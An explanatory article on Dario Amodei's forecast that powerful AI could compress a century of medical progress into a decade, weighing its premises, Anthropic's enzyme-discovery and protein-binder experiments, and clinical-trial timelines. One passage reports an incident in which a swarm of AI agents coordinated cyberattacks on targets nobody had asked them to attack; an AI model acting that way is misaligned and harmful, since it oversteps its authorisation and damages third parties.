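# The "compressed 21st century": Dario Amodei's forecast of a century of medical progress in a decade

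## What Amodei predicted

The "compressed 21st century" is a forecast that artificial intelligence will soon bring about most of a century's medical progress in roughly a decade. Dario Amodei named the forecast and set it out most fully in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Before he worked on AI, he was a biologist whose research included measuring proteins with mass spectrometry and building probes to study small groups of neurons. Amodei (2026) recalled in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he moved into AI in 2014 because he had come to think it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up the search for treatments.

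Before 2024, Amodei and Anthropic had talked much more about the risks of AI than its benefits. Amodei says this was partly because AI companies that advertise the benefits come across as propagandists. He wrote the essay to describe those benefits and what the world could look like "if everything goes right". He calls its predictions guesses, warns that all of it "could very easily be wrong", and hopes a group of experts will write a better-informed version. The numbers below are one informed person's estimates, with no formal model behind them.

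Amodei's central estimate is that, with the help of AI, biology and medicine will make as much progress in 5 to 10 years as human biologists "would have achieved" on their own in 50 to 100. He uses the figure of a tenfold speed-up, which matches 50 years in 5 or 100 in 10, though the ranges allow anything from fivefold to twentyfold. He also describes the forecast as the progress of the whole 21st century. About 75 years of the century remained when he wrote, so the two versions roughly agree.

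### The threshold

The 5 to 10 years do not run from 2024. They run from the arrival of what Amodei calls powerful AI, a system with all of these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, programming and writing. His examples are proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and building difficult codebases from scratch.
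- It can do whatever a person can do when working remotely, through text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. That includes ordering materials and directing experiments, and it does these things better than the most capable humans.
- It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary.
- It has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
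- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where software or the physical world makes it wait.
- The copies can work separately on unrelated tasks, or together as human colleagues would.

Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that picks the experiments, invents new methods and tells people or lab robots what to do, much as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. Software that only analyses biologists' data would not meet this threshold, and Amodei says that picturing AI as a data-analysis tool is the most common misunderstanding of his argument.

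The forecast is also conditional on AI reaching that threshold. Amodei sets aside when, or whether, powerful AI will arrive and predicts only what would happen in the years afterwards. If it arrived in 2040, the predicted medical progress would come later, but the forecast could still be correct.

### The expected results

Amodei says he used no rigorous methodology to compile the list of results and that the list will "almost certainly prove wrong in the details". He qualifies most of the entries, but retellings tend to omit the qualifications.

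| Area | Expected result | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving, drug-resistant strains may hold out; worldwide eradication depends on poverty and inequality |
| Cancer | Incidence and mortality down by 95% or more | Some rare, difficult cancers may well persist |
| Genetic disease | Prevention of most cases by embryo screening; cures for most living patients from a safer descendant of CRISPR gene editing | Conditions that affect a large share of the body's cells may be the last to go |
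| Alzheimer's | Prevention, possibly by fairly simple means | Existing damage may be very difficult to reverse |
| Heart disease, diabetes, obesity, autoimmune disease | Improved treatment | No numerical target |
| Mental illness | Cures or very effective treatment for most conditions, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction | Conditions rooted in the brain's structure may be harder |
| Lifespan | Doubling, to about 150 years | Nobody may know within the period whether it has happened |

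He adds a less medical item, "biological freedom", meaning that people will have full control over things like their weight, appearance and reproduction.

The cancer entry is the most precise, and it goes further than the trend Amodei cites for it. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and infers that human science is already on track to eliminate most cancer this century. "Most" is fair. But a steady 2% annual decline lowers the death rate by about 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and takes nearly 150 years to reach 95%. So the 95% figure needs either something better than the human trend or a speed-up of about fifteenfold over ten years. (A straight-line fall of 2% of today's level each year would get there in under 50 years, but that is not how a percentage decline normally works.)

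The lifespan prediction rests on a weaker extrapolation. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, so Amodei calls another doubling, to about 150, "on trend". The earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, whereas the next would require slowing ageing itself. Amodei acknowledges this difference but trusts the long-run trend anyway. He also points to drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and to turtles that live 200 years. These examples suggest that longer human lives are possible, but they are little evidence that a decade is enough. Ten years is too short to watch anyone reach 150, so the evidence would have to come from biomarkers, which are measurable signs of how fast a body is ageing. Amodei names reliable biomarkers as perhaps the most important missing tool.

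### How far the claim reaches

Amodei rejects the "Singularity", the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days, because building hardware and running biological experiments take time however clever the planner is. He also rejects the opposite view, that data and social obstacles would let better-than-human intelligence add very little.

Amodei predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in the same period, which he admits may sound absurd, but he is "very skeptical" of getting 100 years of progress in a single year. These views are consistent, even though 100 years in one and 1,000 years in ten are the same average rate. Experiments take time, and some have to follow others. Running thousands of projects side by side multiplies what a decade can produce, but it cannot fit a chain of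 experiments that takes several years into one year.

Amodei applies the tenfold claim to both biology and neuroscience, for the same reasons. He is less confident about subjects further from the laboratory. He is hopeful about economic development but less certain of it, because economies involve so many human constraints. He describes 20% annual growth in poor countries as a "dream scenario", not the default. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace.

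Amodei guesses that a good fraction of the new medicine's health benefits, "maybe 50%", could reach even the poorest countries within the same 5 to 10 years. That schedule is fast, since any treatment that arrives late in the period would have almost no time to spread.

### What would count as success

Scoring the forecast requires first deciding what counts as progress. The tenfold rate refers to discoveries, while most of the table refers to treatments that work. The cancer entry refers to incidence across whole populations, which cannot fall by 95% until very large numbers of people have received some preventive treatment.

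Amodei has since separated these stages himself. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he listed biological discovery, manufacture, regulatory approval and delivery to everyone. He said that Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, and that polio persists in remote places some 50 years after there was a vaccine. He did not estimate how long the whole sequence would take for "the cure for everything", but said it would be faster than anything the world has seen and would still have limits.

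The middle reading, in which approved medicines work and are in use at least in rich countries, probably fits the 2024 essay best. Amodei includes time for clinical trials (tests of a treatment in people) in the 5 to 10 years, so a laboratory result alone, such as a long list of promising molecules in year ten, would not be enough. He explicitly makes worldwide eradication depend on other things, so on this reading a malaria vaccine that worked would count even if it had not yet reached every village.

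A harder problem is finding a baseline, because once powerful AI is at work in biology, nobody can observe what human biologists would have done without it. As rough substitutes, Amodei suggests looking at what the 20th century achieved, extrapolating from the first two decades of the 21st, or asking what "10 CRISPRs and 50 CAR-Ts" would bring (CAR-T is a therapy that reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer). These convey the scale of the claim, but two honest judges using them could disagree by decades. Even the recent past is not a baseline free of AI, because specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, were already contributing to biology when Amodei wrote.

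Counting major discoveries is one way to make the claim more testable. Amodei puts the current rate at about one a year, so ten times that rate would yield 50 to 100 in 5 to 10 years. But it is hard to judge which discoveries are major, and a count made at the end of the period could miss some whose importance was not yet clear. By Amodei's account, biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to see that it could be a general tool for editing genes.

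Death rates are less open to argument. If a tenfold acceleration translated directly into patient outcomes, the 2% annual fall in cancer deaths would become about 18% a year, which any national registry would show. But death rates respond late, because a drug has to be approved and widely used before it affects them. The lack of a faster decline would therefore prove little in the first few years but would be strong evidence against the forecast by year ten.

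### Whether the clock has started

In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, but allowed that it might take much longer. In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* repeated the definition and said that such a system could be one to two years away or considerably further out. In the February interview with Patel, Amodei said "We don't have that now" and added that everyone in Washington would know if it existed. His hunch, at roughly even odds, was that it would arrive in one to two years, "maybe more like one to three", and he gave a 90% chance of it arriving within ten. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* said powerful AI was likely if existing trends in AI training continued for "only a year or two longer".

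So the earliest plausible start date has slipped by about a year since the essay appeared. That isn't much, and Amodei told Patel he would not be surprised to be off by a year or two. If the start is 2027 or 2028, the predicted progress would be complete between 2032 and 2038. In August, Amodei called the failure to deliver cures so far the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*. It may be a fair criticism of the industry, but the 2024 forecast did not predict cures by now, so their absence is not evidence for or against it.

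Amodei has not always kept to those terms. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". He counted from the date of writing and did not mention that powerful AI would have to exist first, which moves the deadline to between 2031 and 2036. The sentence links to the 2024 essay, so it may just be shorthand. The wording for investors in November also varied. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) described a video promising an end to cancer and Alzheimer's within a decade, while Anthropic wrote on its share-offering site that AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach".

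The start date also depends partly on how fast companies choose to develop AI. In the September essay, Amodei reported that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and he called for companies to slow down. He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, which implies that he did not think they had reached them yet. In November he compared the new pace of development to a car that can suddenly go 200 miles per hour after doing 60, and said Anthropic would drive at 90, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. If the industry slows down, the cures will come later even if the 5-to-10-year estimate is right.

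Current models already meet some of the definition. They work at the required speed, since Amodei took the figure of 10 to 100 times human speed from the systems of 2024. They are also well advanced in programming. Amodei told Patel that some Anthropic engineers no longer write any code, and in June he said that models write most of the code at major AI companies, with similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. In February, before the faster progress of the summer, models were further behind at using a computer as a person does. Scores on OSWorld, a test of that skill, had risen from about 15% to between 65 and 70% in 15 months, but Amodei still regarded reliability as an obstacle.

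Copies can evidently work together too, though the clearest example is alarming. Amodei describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face in which a swarm of agents coordinated cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. The agents showed the capacity for teamwork described in the definition, but not the obedience that a medical research programme would need.

The part of the definition that matters most for medicine is the hardest to check. By November Amodei was writing that AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain", but the definition requires superiority across most relevant fields, and he has proposed no test for it beyond expecting that people would know. He told Patel in February that his one small remaining doubt concerned tasks whose results are difficult to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel, or making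 a fundamental discovery like CRISPR. Code can be checked by running it, so a model can learn from the results millions of times over. He was almost certain that skill at checkable tasks would carry over to the others, and said that it was already doing so. But the tenfold estimate is about discoveries like CRISPR, so a system could meet most of the definition and still lack the ability the medical forecast depends on.

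## Why more intelligence might speed up biology tenfold

Amodei's tenfold estimate depends on how much extra intelligence helps when everything else in the laboratory stays the same. He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence, by analogy with economics. An air force that already has a pilot for every plane gains little by hiring more pilots, because planes have become the limiting factor. Amodei wants people to ask how much being smarter would help with a given task, how soon it would help, and what else would limit progress.

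In the analogy, the air force only hires more pilots, whereas powerful AI would supply greater ability and speed as well as far greater numbers. The AI researcher François Chollet has conjectured that ability alone has a limit. According to the newsletter Noahpinion, he compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, where each improvement eventually matters less, though he grants that clever people have not quite reached the limit. Even if Chollet is right, millions of fast copies of an excellent biologist would greatly increase the world's supply of biologists.

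Amodei guesses that five factors would limit what extra intelligence can do:

- Speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow earlier ones.
- Need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
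- Constraints from humans. These include laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei thinks the first three matter most in biology, and that human constraints come in later, at the trial stage. Cell cultures can take days or weeks, and animal experiments can take months. Data is plentiful but rarely clean. When Amodei measured proteins as a biologist, his data did not show which cells, or which part of the cell, they came from, and a cleverer analyst probably could not have worked that out from the measurements.

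Amodei expects intelligence to be "heavily bottlenecked" by these limits at first, then gradually to find ways around them, for instance by replacing an animal experiment with one on cells or by making trials cheaper. Only physical laws are absolute. But the forecast covers ten years, so a workaround that takes six years to build can help only in the last four.

### The four premises

Amodei does not number his argument, but it comes down to four premises:

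1. About one enabling discovery a year drives more than half of biology's progress. An enabling discovery is a new tool, technique or concept that makes many later advances possible, such as CRISPR, genome sequencing or the germ theory of disease.
2. A shortage of talent limits the rate of these discoveries.
3. Most of them do not depend on each other, so researchers can pursue many at once.
4. Powerful AI can act as a "virtual biologist" that runs the whole research process.

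The premise about enabling discoveries is the least controversial. Even Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face who criticised the forecast in *The Einstein AI model* (2025), agrees that these discoveries account for most scientific progress and estimates that one or two occur each year.

But the premise does not yield a tenfold speed-up by itself. If enabling discoveries drive half of progress and AI makes only those ten times faster, the overall rate rises to 5.5 times the old one. The gain is smaller if the other half of the work can't start until the discoveries are made. A project with five years of work on a tool and five on its uses would then take five and a half years instead of ten. A tenfold speed-up therefore also depends on Amodei's further claim that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the tools, and on it following quickly.

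Amodei gives three reasons for thinking that talent is the scarce resource. The same few people often make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries could have been made years earlier, and they often start as small projects that few people think are promising.

All of this evidence comes from past successes. Scientists who make one major discovery get money, equipment and good students, so a second is not purely a sign of skill. The list leaves out small projects that failed, so it can't be used to estimate how often such projects succeed. One of Amodei's own examples, genome sequencing, depended heavily on the Human Genome Project, a 13-year international effort that cost billions of dollars. He also notes that the inventors of important techniques often struggled for support, as with mRNA vaccines. In his own scheme, that lack of support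 is a constraint from humans. More intelligence removes it only if AI makes neglected ideas so cheap to pursue that nobody has to be persuaded to support them.

Both Amodei and Wolf rely on the 25-year delay over CRISPR, and both get its history slightly wrong. Nobody knew in the 1980s that it was an immune system. In 1987, Japanese researchers reported only an odd run of repeated DNA with no known purpose. In 2005, several groups found that some of the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which was the first good clue to an immune function. Finding those matches required databases of many bacterial and viral genomes, which barely existed before the late 1990s. Experiments confirmed the immune function in 2007, and in 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed that they could direct one of its proteins to cut chosen DNA.

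The gap between knowing what CRISPR did and having a gene-editing tool was about five years, rather than 25. More good biologists might well have shortened every stage, but for much of the first 18 years a lack of sequence data was probably the limiting factor. AlphaFold, which Amodei treats as a proof of principle, also needed both insight and data. Its developers trained it on roughly 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over five decades.

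Enabling discoveries are also less often independent than Amodei suggests when he says that "many, perhaps most" can proceed in parallel. Researchers found CRISPR by reading sequenced DNA, and the designers of mRNA vaccines for Covid worked from the virus's genome, so two items on his list depended on a third, DNA sequencing. Running ten times as many projects in parallel would also require many more benches, animals and technicians, and a shortage of these would limit what more intelligence could achieve.

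Amodei also uses the virtual biologist to answer the complaint that AI cannot produce more data or make it better. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to the essay, instead puts faster experiments and a better grasp of biological complexity first, because they make it possible to build useful AI models of cells, which then make tools like CRISPR easier to invent. Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, is more hopeful. He thinks biologists are now learning, as AI researchers did before them, that human expertise can get in the way of increasingly powerful computers.

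### Whether AI can ask new questions

Wolf doubts that AI companies are training the right kind of intelligence. He says he was an excellent student who became a mediocre researcher, because he could answer questions but found it hard to challenge what he had learned. He thinks current models resemble that student. Companies test them on questions with known answers, while Copernicus and Einstein made progress by rejecting what everyone around them believed. If current trends continue, Wolf expects "a country of yes-men on servers". According to Fortune (2025), he has said that asking the question is the hard part of science and that the answer is often obvious afterwards.

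Adding more copies would not help if they all lacked the same ability. But the objection matters less for medicine's many old, well-posed questions, such as what causes Alzheimer's disease. A model that was only good at answering questions could still make progress on these if existing tools were sufficient. Amodei's argument is mainly about new tools, though, and for those Wolf's doubt is serious. Wolf suggests testing it by taking a recent discovery that a model has not learned about and seeing whether the model starts asking the questions that led to it.

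### What delays do to the total

Suppose all four premises are true. The speed-up still cannot begin on the first day, because experiments have latency, the time from start to result however many run side by side. The calculation below is not Amodei's. It assumes that biology makes one year's worth of progress per year until the first projects started by AI mature, after L years, and ten years' worth per year from then on. The total after ten years is

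L + 10 × (10 − L) = 100 − 9L.

| Delay (L) | Progress in ten years | Later rate needed for a full 100 years' worth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 82 years' worth | about 12 times the old rate |
| 5 years | 55 years' worth | 19 times |
| 8 years | 28 years' worth | 46 times |

A five-year delay keeps the result just inside Amodei's range of 50 to 100 years. The short version of the forecast, 50 years of progress in five, leaves much less room for delay. The total over five years is 50 − 9L, so even a two-year delay cuts it to 32. A laboratory technique might mature in two years, but a medicine that has to pass clinical trials takes considerably longer.

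Running more projects in parallel can raise the later rate, and Amodei says "10x or more", so the higher rates in the table are possible. But parallel work does not shorten L or help with serial dependence, where one step cannot begin until another has finished. If each step takes three years, only three can be completed one after another in a decade, however many laboratories are working. CRISPR needed about four steps: noticing the repeats, matching the DNA between them to viruses, confirming the immune function and directing the protein. At three years each, they would take 12 years. AI could reduce the number of experimental rounds needed by learning more from each, as Amodei expects. For a chain of ten discoveries to fit into a decade, the steps would have to average one year each.

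### The enzyme search

In September 2026 Anthropic published something close to a direct test of the argument about enabling discoveries. The announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), links to Amodei's essay and begins with examples of tools that came from somebody noticing an oddity in nature. Anthropic had formed a research group that spring to find out whether AI could make such discoveries systematically.

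Scientists asked the model Claude Mythos 5, in a single brief, to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), the search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, across 949 agent sessions. One agent did each task and another checked it, and the agents could add tasks of their own. They recovered about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review.

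One report came from a digression, when an agent reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme, in a virus that infects bacteria, wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Anthropic named the system array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. The row resembles a CRISPR array but lacks the genes that normally accompany one.

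*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, argues that conventional software tends to miss such anomalies because researchers have to specify in advance which features count as new. Conventional searches can still be powerful. MIT has described how Feng Zhang, Eugene Koonin and colleagues, who knew what they were looking for, built an algorithm to mine similar databases for new CRISPR systems.

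Anthropic's scientists then checked ART in the laboratory and found that the array produces distinct short RNAs. In published data from a virus that infects *Staphylococcus*, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on those RNAs, and nobody at Anthropic knows what the system does. The company is interested because the few known systems with the same features can all cut, copy or paste DNA.

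Biologists disputed how much of this was new. Anthropic had acknowledged that earlier studies identified the enzyme, and claimed only the repeats and the partner gene as new. One biologist objected in a viral post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. MIT Technology Review called the agents' contribution grunt work, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). But Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the work an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biological discovery, as Zhang Mengran (2026) reported in China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

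Credit for the discovery is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says he described the system in 2022, according to *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado sus ideas* (Martínez Ron, 2026). *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (Recul, 2026) reported that the description was in unpublished doctoral work. The Irish Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reported that Mestre's team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations, which Anthropic denies.

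If the model had learned the pattern from Mestre, the search would not be evidence of discovery. Yoon and colleagues point to transcripts in which the agent recognises the repeats in the DNA itself, and to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence of how the agent spotted the pattern, but it does not by itself rule out that the model had seen the pattern before. If the agent found the pattern independently, Mestre may still deserve credit for finding it first, but the search would show that AI can notice something nobody told it to look for. It would also be mild evidence against Wolf's view, although the agent did not overturn any accepted belief and people had chosen the enzyme family.

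If a person had already noticed the pattern in 2022, noticing it probably was not what held the field back. ART is roughly where CRISPR was in 1987, with strange repeats and no known function. Anthropic thinks searches like this could reduce weeks or months of expert analysis to hours. For CRISPR, saving even a full year at that stage would have cut 25 years to 24. AI would have to find many such systems and help work out what they do before the gain approached tenfold.

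### The protein-binder experiment

A month earlier, Anthropic had tested its models on the better-defined task of designing binders, which are proteins that latch on to a chosen target protein. Many modern medicines work by binding. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), the models Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview designed small binders from scratch.

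Each model worked on most of the targets together for 48 hours, with up to 12,500 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. Mythos Preview also worked on the targets separately, with 24 hours and up to 2,500 chip-hours for each. Anthropic supplied a long prompt, research papers and access to chips for running publicly available protein-design software. After that, its staff approved access requests, kept the systems running and ordered the finished designs, but gave no scientific guidance. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and tested them.

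Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, and the models succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. Tests on a sixteenth were inconclusive. When the models worked on the targets together, 22.6% of Opus 4.8's designs bound, as did 26.7% of Mythos Preview's. Mythos Preview's rate was 35.1% when it worked on each target separately. Anthropic says 10 to 15% is typical for the field. For at least four targets, the models' designs matched or beat the strongest binding previously reported.

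None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein demonstrably worked. Opus 4.8 succeeded against TNFα, the target of the arthritis drug Humira, but the generally more capable Mythos Preview did not, and Anthropic isn't sure why. A more generally intelligent model does not reliably get better results on a particular biological problem.

The comparison with the field is also imperfect. The 10 to 15% comes from a public database of other groups' designs, not from human experts given the same targets and computing time. Many of the targets were standard benchmarks, though Anthropic added some from recent competitions and told the models to check that their designs were original.

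The experiment supports part of the virtual-biologist premise. In Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development*, an interviewer recalled the biologist Claus Wilke's view that one of the leading binder-design programs still needs extensive testing and a lot of research taste. The models apparently supplied some of that taste, and designing a binder took a day or two instead of weeks or months. But they could not shorten the laboratory testing, which still takes weeks. If design and testing each took four weeks, cutting design to two days would reduce the cycle from eight weeks to a little over four, less than a twofold gain.

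AI can more easily shorten laboratory delays that have nothing to do with biology. In Anthropic's chemistry test, a contract laboratory delivered its report on a sample four days after the first measurement, partly because its chemists analyse one molecule at a time. Claude produced a report from the raw files within 25 minutes. The time saved could add up over many rounds of experiments.

Anthropic notes that small binders are not a standard type of drug, and that strong binding is only the first step towards a drug. The AI newsletter Transformer has argued more generally that AI is best at solving molecular problems, and that these are the furthest removed from common diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's.

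### The comparison with mathematics

AI has gone much further in mathematics. Anthropic reported in August that AI agents were solving several Erdős problems a month. These are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and some of those solved had been open for decades. AI has also proved famous conjectures. Mathematicians need no laboratory to check a proof, and a computer can verify every step if it is written in a formal language. A model can therefore try an idea, find the mistake and try again many times in the days a cell culture takes to grow. In the calculation above, mathematics is the case where L is close to zero.

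This is strong evidence that intelligence was the limiting factor for many mathematical problems, and that AI can produce new knowledge. It makes Amodei's assumption of superhuman scientific ability more plausible. It is much weaker evidence about the pace of biology, because mathematicians rarely have to wait for experiments or collect data from noisy living systems.

Proofs of famous conjectures do not fully answer Wolf's objection either, because a conjecture is a question somebody has already asked. In 2025 he expected AI to soon produce proofs more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but said he would not count them as paradigm shifts. He would be more impressed by AI that connected unrelated fields and proposed a new area of research.

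Biology's nearest equivalent to a proof checker would be a simulation or cell experiment that reliably predicted what a treatment does in patients. Amodei thinks AI might help develop one. For most diseases nothing that reliable exists yet, so researchers still have to test treatments in people.

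## What stands between a discovery and a cure

Testing treatments in people is the slowest stage of medicine, and Amodei expects it to become much faster. He blames some of the delay on bureaucracy, but most of it on the fact that drugs usually "barely work". The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to show that patients are better off. A drug that works very well needs a smaller trial and gets approved more easily. Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months, and says two months would arguably have been enough. He estimates that a highly effective drug would take about a year from start to finish. If companies test many such drugs at once and need only "a few tries", he argues, medicine could still be transformed in 5 to 10 years.

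Trial statistics support him on the size of the effect. Many trials compare how often something bad, such as a death or an infection, happens in two equal groups. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual standard of significance, a trial needs roughly

events = 31.4 / (ln h)²

where h is the rate of events with the drug divided by the rate without it. A drug that cuts the rate by 20% needs about 630 events. One that cuts it by 80% needs about 12, so its trial can be far smaller or shorter.

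Testing a drug's safety does not get easier when the drug works better. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people. If the side effect takes three years to appear, they also have to wait three years.

### How long trials take

OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) puts the median time in clinical development at 8.3 years and the approval rate for drugs entering phase I at 7.9%. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* attributes the 8.3-year figure to an analysis of innovative drugs by Brown. The 7.9% figure comes from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a US trade body that tracked thousands of drug programmes from 2011 to 2020. In that decade, successful drugs spent an average of 2.3 years in phase I (which mainly tests safety), 3.6 in phase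 II (which looks for early signs of benefit) and 3.3 in phase III (which aims to confirm the benefit in more people). Regulatory review took another 1.3 years.

Neither trend since then supports Amodei's forecast. The success rate fell to 6.7% for 2014 to 2023, according to Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024). OpenAI reports that the average trial lengthened from 83 months in 2008–2013 to 90 months in 2014–2018.

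Cancer medicine offers a rough test of whether better drugs get through development faster. Doctors give some cancer drugs only to patients whose tumours have a particular feature, which tends to make the drugs more effective in those patients. In *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology*, drugs developed with a personalised strategy spent a median of 58.8 months in clinical development, against 93.5 for the rest. That is 37% less time, in the direction Amodei predicts, but still almost five years. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* includes a faster case, the lung-cancer drug adagrasib, which took 2.9 years with the help of three programmes for speeding up promising drugs.

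The table below assumes a year of laboratory work before each round of trials.

| Length of trials | Example | Complete rounds in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3 years | Median innovative drug | 1 |
| 4.9 years | Median personalised cancer drug | 1 |
| 2.9 years | Adagrasib | 2 |
| 1 year | Amodei's estimate | 5 |

A low success rate is a much smaller problem than a long trial. At a success rate of 7.9%, it takes about 13 candidates on average to get one approval, and 28 to have a 90% chance of at least one. With time for five rounds of trials, researchers could reach that 90% chance by testing six candidates in each round. If they tested only one per round, each would need about a 37% chance of success, nearly five times the present rate. Neither seems out of reach for powerful AI. With time for only one round, though, researchers would have to test all 28 candidates at once and couldn't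 use the failures to design better ones. If the candidates all rest on the same mistaken idea about the disease, they will probably all fail.

So the forecast depends heavily on the one-year trial, which Amodei suggested again in his February 2026 interview with Patel. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replied that he was conflating a trial's chance of success with its speed. A better drug is more likely to pass, but researchers still have to recruit 1,000 patients across ten hospitals, satisfy regulators and wait for the drug to act. I'd qualify this slightly, because the formula above means a much better drug needs fewer patients.

 

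Teslo's point holds for everything that doesn't depend on the number of patients, and some of that is avoidable. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator. Teslo wants America to copy this system for phase I, and informal interviews Teslo held with industry leaders suggest that Australian sites begin dosing patients about twice as fast as US sites. AI can help with recruitment and paperwork, and OpenAI cites an estimate that such tools could cut clinical timelines by more than 20%, which would bring 8.3 years down to about 6.6. Even eliminating review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would save less than a year, because the agency has already cut its review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992.

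In the earlier latency calculation, a decade produces about 25 years' worth of progress if the delay is 8.3 years, and 82 years' worth if design and trials take one year each.

### Whether COVID vaccines are a fair precedent

The Covid-19 vaccines show that trials can go very fast. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* reports that clinical development took eight months for the BioNTech/Pfizer and Janssen vaccines, against a median of 7.3 years for infectious-disease medicines in Europe. Janssen's vaccine did not use mRNA, so the speed did not depend on a single technology.

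Much of the work on the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 was finished before the pandemic began. Researchers had spent about 15 years making mRNA usable as a medicine, and studies of earlier coronaviruses had taught them which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. Governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies overlapped phases they would normally run in sequence.

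Powerful AI might supply the equivalent of the earlier research, and governments could spend emergency money on other diseases. The speed of the results is harder to copy, because few diseases make so many healthy people sick so quickly. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people in their vaccine trial during the pandemic and counted 170 Covid-19 cases within months, 162 of them in the placebo group.

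Amodei's two-month figure is shorter than the Covid vaccine precedent. Even for emergency use, the FDA wanted at least two months of safety data on a typical volunteer after the last dose, and it did not fully approve the Pfizer vaccine until August 2021. Finishing the whole process in two months would probably have meant accepting much weaker evidence or deliberately infecting volunteers.

### Diseases that take decades

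A reader of Asimov Press defended Amodei by imagining an AI-designed drug that restores every patient with a chronic disease to perfect health within a few months. Nobody would need 15 years of studies to see that it worked. This is a good argument about treating people who are already ill, but it does not apply to prevention, because the volunteers start out healthy and should still look healthy a few months later, with or without the drug.

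One example is Alzheimer's disease, which Amodei expects AI to make preventable. Suppose 1% of the people in a trial would normally develop it each year. With 1,000 people in each group, a drug that immediately prevented 80% of cases would leave two new cases after a year, compared with ten in the control group, which is just enough by the formula. The disease's slow development is a bigger obstacle than its rarity, because it begins in the brain 15 to 20 years before symptoms. A drug that blocked its first steps might do little for people with advanced damage, and doctors would go on diagnosing them at similar rates in both groups for years.

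Treatments for ageing are even harder to test. Teslo notes that showing an effect on mortality would mean following large numbers of people for decades. Amodei accepts that ageing research needs a faster cycle of experiments, and hopes the better laboratory models he expects from AI will provide one.

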